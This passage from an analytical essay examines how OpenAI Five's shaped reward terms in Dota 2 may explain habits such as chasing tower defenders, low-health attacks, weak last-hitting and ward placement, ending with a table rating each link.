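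The habit of chasing visible enemies survived into 2019. In the first game against OG, all five of OpenAI Five's heroes attacked the tier 2 tower in the middle lane. A few defenders arrived just before it fell, and most of the heroes chased them a fair distance away. This fits the reward very well, because every hero received the full reward for buildings, wherever the hero was. A hero that left a tower that was about to fall and hunted a defender could therefore collect both rewards. However, driving off defenders is also a sensible way to win a game.

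Some commentators had another theory about The International, that the bots preferred a 90% chance of winning by one point to a 51% chance of winning by fifty, and so could not take the risks that a losing team needs. That preference would make sense for an agent trained only on the result, since the size of its lead would not affect its reward. The shaped reward, however, was higher for larger leads. It could also discourage gambles, but because a losing team could still earn reward by collecting gold.

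How strongly the reward discouraged risky attacks by a losing team depends on whether the reward for winning was exempt from game-time weighting, as in 2019, or shrank over time like the other rewards, as in the 2018 description. Suppose that at minute 35 a desperate attack would raise a team's chance of winning from 5% to 15% and decide the game at once. The attack is worthwhile if each hero loses less than the equivalent of about 1,160 gold with the exemption, or about 330 gold without it. If the 2018 description still applied in August, the reward may well have made the bots too timid once they fell behind.

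### The reward change between the two matches

OpenAI's developers also suspected that the reward was partly responsible. The Register reports that they changed it on the night between the first defeat and the second match. Filip Wolski, a member of the technical staff, said that the team had lowered the intermediate rewards, such as those for kills and gold, in the hope that the bots "would focus more on winning the game".

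He gave no amounts. An overnight change made for a match is hard to reconcile with the account by Berner and colleagues, who mention only minor tweaks when the game itself changed. They may have thought the change too small to include, or reversed it soon afterwards.

The reporter found the bots less jittery and more aggressive in the second match. They headed for the towers within the first two minutes and took an early lead of nine kills to four, but they lost the match.

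This is the only reported case in which OpenAI changed the shaped reward and people then watched the same system play, but it is almost useless as a test. The system had hardly any time to learn from the new reward. OpenAI's log of changes shows about 7,000 training iterations between 18 and 26 August, or roughly 900 a day, in a run that had already completed more than 84,000. One day therefore added only about 1% to the training, and some of that would have gone into teaching the value function to predict the new reward amounts. The bots also faced a different team. If the smaller rewards for kills had already changed how the bots played, many early kills are not the change one would expect.

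### Habits that don't match the obvious term

The health reward should make heroes careful when they are nearly dead, because losing a point of health reduces the reward about five times as much near zero health as near full health. Yet Berner and colleagues highlight that the final agent would attack with low-health heroes. Human players are often cautious then, but OpenAI Five seemed to have a "very finely-tuned understanding" of when the risk was worth taking.

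The reward can account for a nearly dead hero taking more risk to get a kill than a healthy one, because the total loss from a death depends on how much health the hero had left. A hero loses 3 points if it dies from full health but only 1.44 if it dies from a tenth of its health. For two level 10 heroes at τ = 1, after the zero-sum subtraction, killing an opponent who began the fight at full health earns each member of the team about 1.01 points. Each member loses the same amount when a teammate dies from full health, but only 0.70 when the teammate was at a tenth of its health. A nearly dead hero therefore breaks even when its chance of dying is about 1.4 times its chance of getting the kill, while a healthy hero breaks even when the two chances are equal.

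The curve therefore discourages small losses of health when a hero is already low, but it also leaves that hero with less to lose in an all-or-nothing attack. The reward may even have encouraged the habit. Skill must also have played a part, because the network received the exact health of every visible unit, while humans have to estimate whether an attack will succeed.

A smaller example from June 2018 fits the health term more directly. The network had no input for shrapnel zones, areas where an ability damages anyone standing in them. The heroes still learned to walk out of the zones, though not to avoid entering them, which OpenAI explained by noting that the network could detect their falling health. Each loss of health immediately reduced the reward, so leaving the zone stopped further reductions.

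Last-hitting is harder to trace to the reward. OpenAI called the June version weak at last-hitting, and Blitz judged it to be around the median for Dota players. With the positive last-hit weight in the 2018 description, a hero gained 0.37 points for landing the final blow on a melee creep, which should have been a strong incentive. OpenAI's explanation is that attacking towers takes time away from farming. A tier 1 tower was worth about six such last hits to each hero, so attacking towers could easily earn more reward than farming. That would explain why a hero attempted fewer last hits, but not why it was bad at the ones it did attempt.

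Alternatively, the training code may already have used the negative weight that appears in the 2019 table. A hero would then have gained only 0.05 points from landing the final blow, so mediocre last-hitting would not be surprising. But a half-trained network could also have bad timing, so this habit is far too weak as evidence to settle which sign OpenAI used.

The last version of OpenAI Five used up items and abilities with long recharge times more readily than humans, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. For items, much of the difference probably comes from a script that, until a certain point in the game, bought a replacement whenever a hero used up a potion or a similar item. Spending the gold didn't reduce the reward, and a potion raised it immediately by restoring health, so there was little reason to save one.

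The reward had no term for keeping an ability ready, so the heroes had to learn the value of doing so through later fights. With the final horizon and game-time weighting, which only slightly favour immediate use, using an ability two minutes from now has to earn about 28% more reward than using it immediately. At the 60-second horizon of early training, the later use would have to earn about eight times as much, and Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five's style kept many characteristics learned early on. It is also possible that humans save their abilities for too long and OpenAI Five was right to use them sooner.

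Some of the wasted abilities were plain mistakes. As the bots came under pressure against paiN, Cook saw one hero cast her most important spell with no enemy heroes nearby and another use a disabling spell on a single small monster. The reward included a small penalty for spending mana, which discouraged casting for no purpose.

The reward may not explain every odd habit. The reward table has no entry for wards, and in August 2018 OpenAI described how its heroes often dropped them in the direction they happened to be walking. The developers suspected that one output of the network was choosing both where to move and where to place a ward, and had learned mainly to move, so they split it in two. WIN.gg still complained of wards in questionable places later that month, so the split may not have solved the problem.

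### How strong each link is

In the table, "tested" means that OpenAI removed the relevant reward term and reported a result. "Plausible" means that the reward predicts the habit, but so does something else. "Unsupported" means that the published reward gives no reason for the habit, or gives a reason for the opposite.

| Habit | What the reward predicts | Main rival explanation | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
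| Five heroes in one lane | More reward in the short term | Opponents with the same habit | Tested only through the lane penalty, which had little benefit |
| Frequent moves across the map (final version) | The opposite, from the lane penalty | Random assignments in training | Unsupported |
| Early group fights | Fights only when likely to win | Free healing from extra couriers | Plausible, but weak |
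| Early attacks on towers | Towers worth more early | Extra couriers, or good strategy | Plausible |
| Stealing kills | A small gain at low team spirit | Lack of skill | Plausible |
| Selfless teamwork | Helping pays at high team spirit | Five copies of one network | Plausible |
| Gold for supports (June 2018) | Gold worth the same to every hero | A single line-up | Plausible |
| Gold concentrated in the strongest heroes (later) | No immediate preference | Longer horizon, scripts | Unsupported |
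| Repeated trips to Roshan | 5 points per hero, if the term existed | Randomized health, missing information | Plausible |
| Kills without a long-term plan | Kills and gold both pay | Self-play opponents, too little training | Unsupported |
| Chasing defenders from a falling tower | Both rewards at once | Good strategy | Plausible |
| Attacks at low health | Less to lose by dying | Exact information | Plausible |
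| Median last-hitting (June 2018) | Better last-hitting, if the weight was positive | Lack of skill | Unsupported |
| Free use of items and abilities | A slight preference for using them now | Scripted replacements, human hoarding | Plausible |
| Badly placed wards | Nothing | A shared network output | Unsupported |
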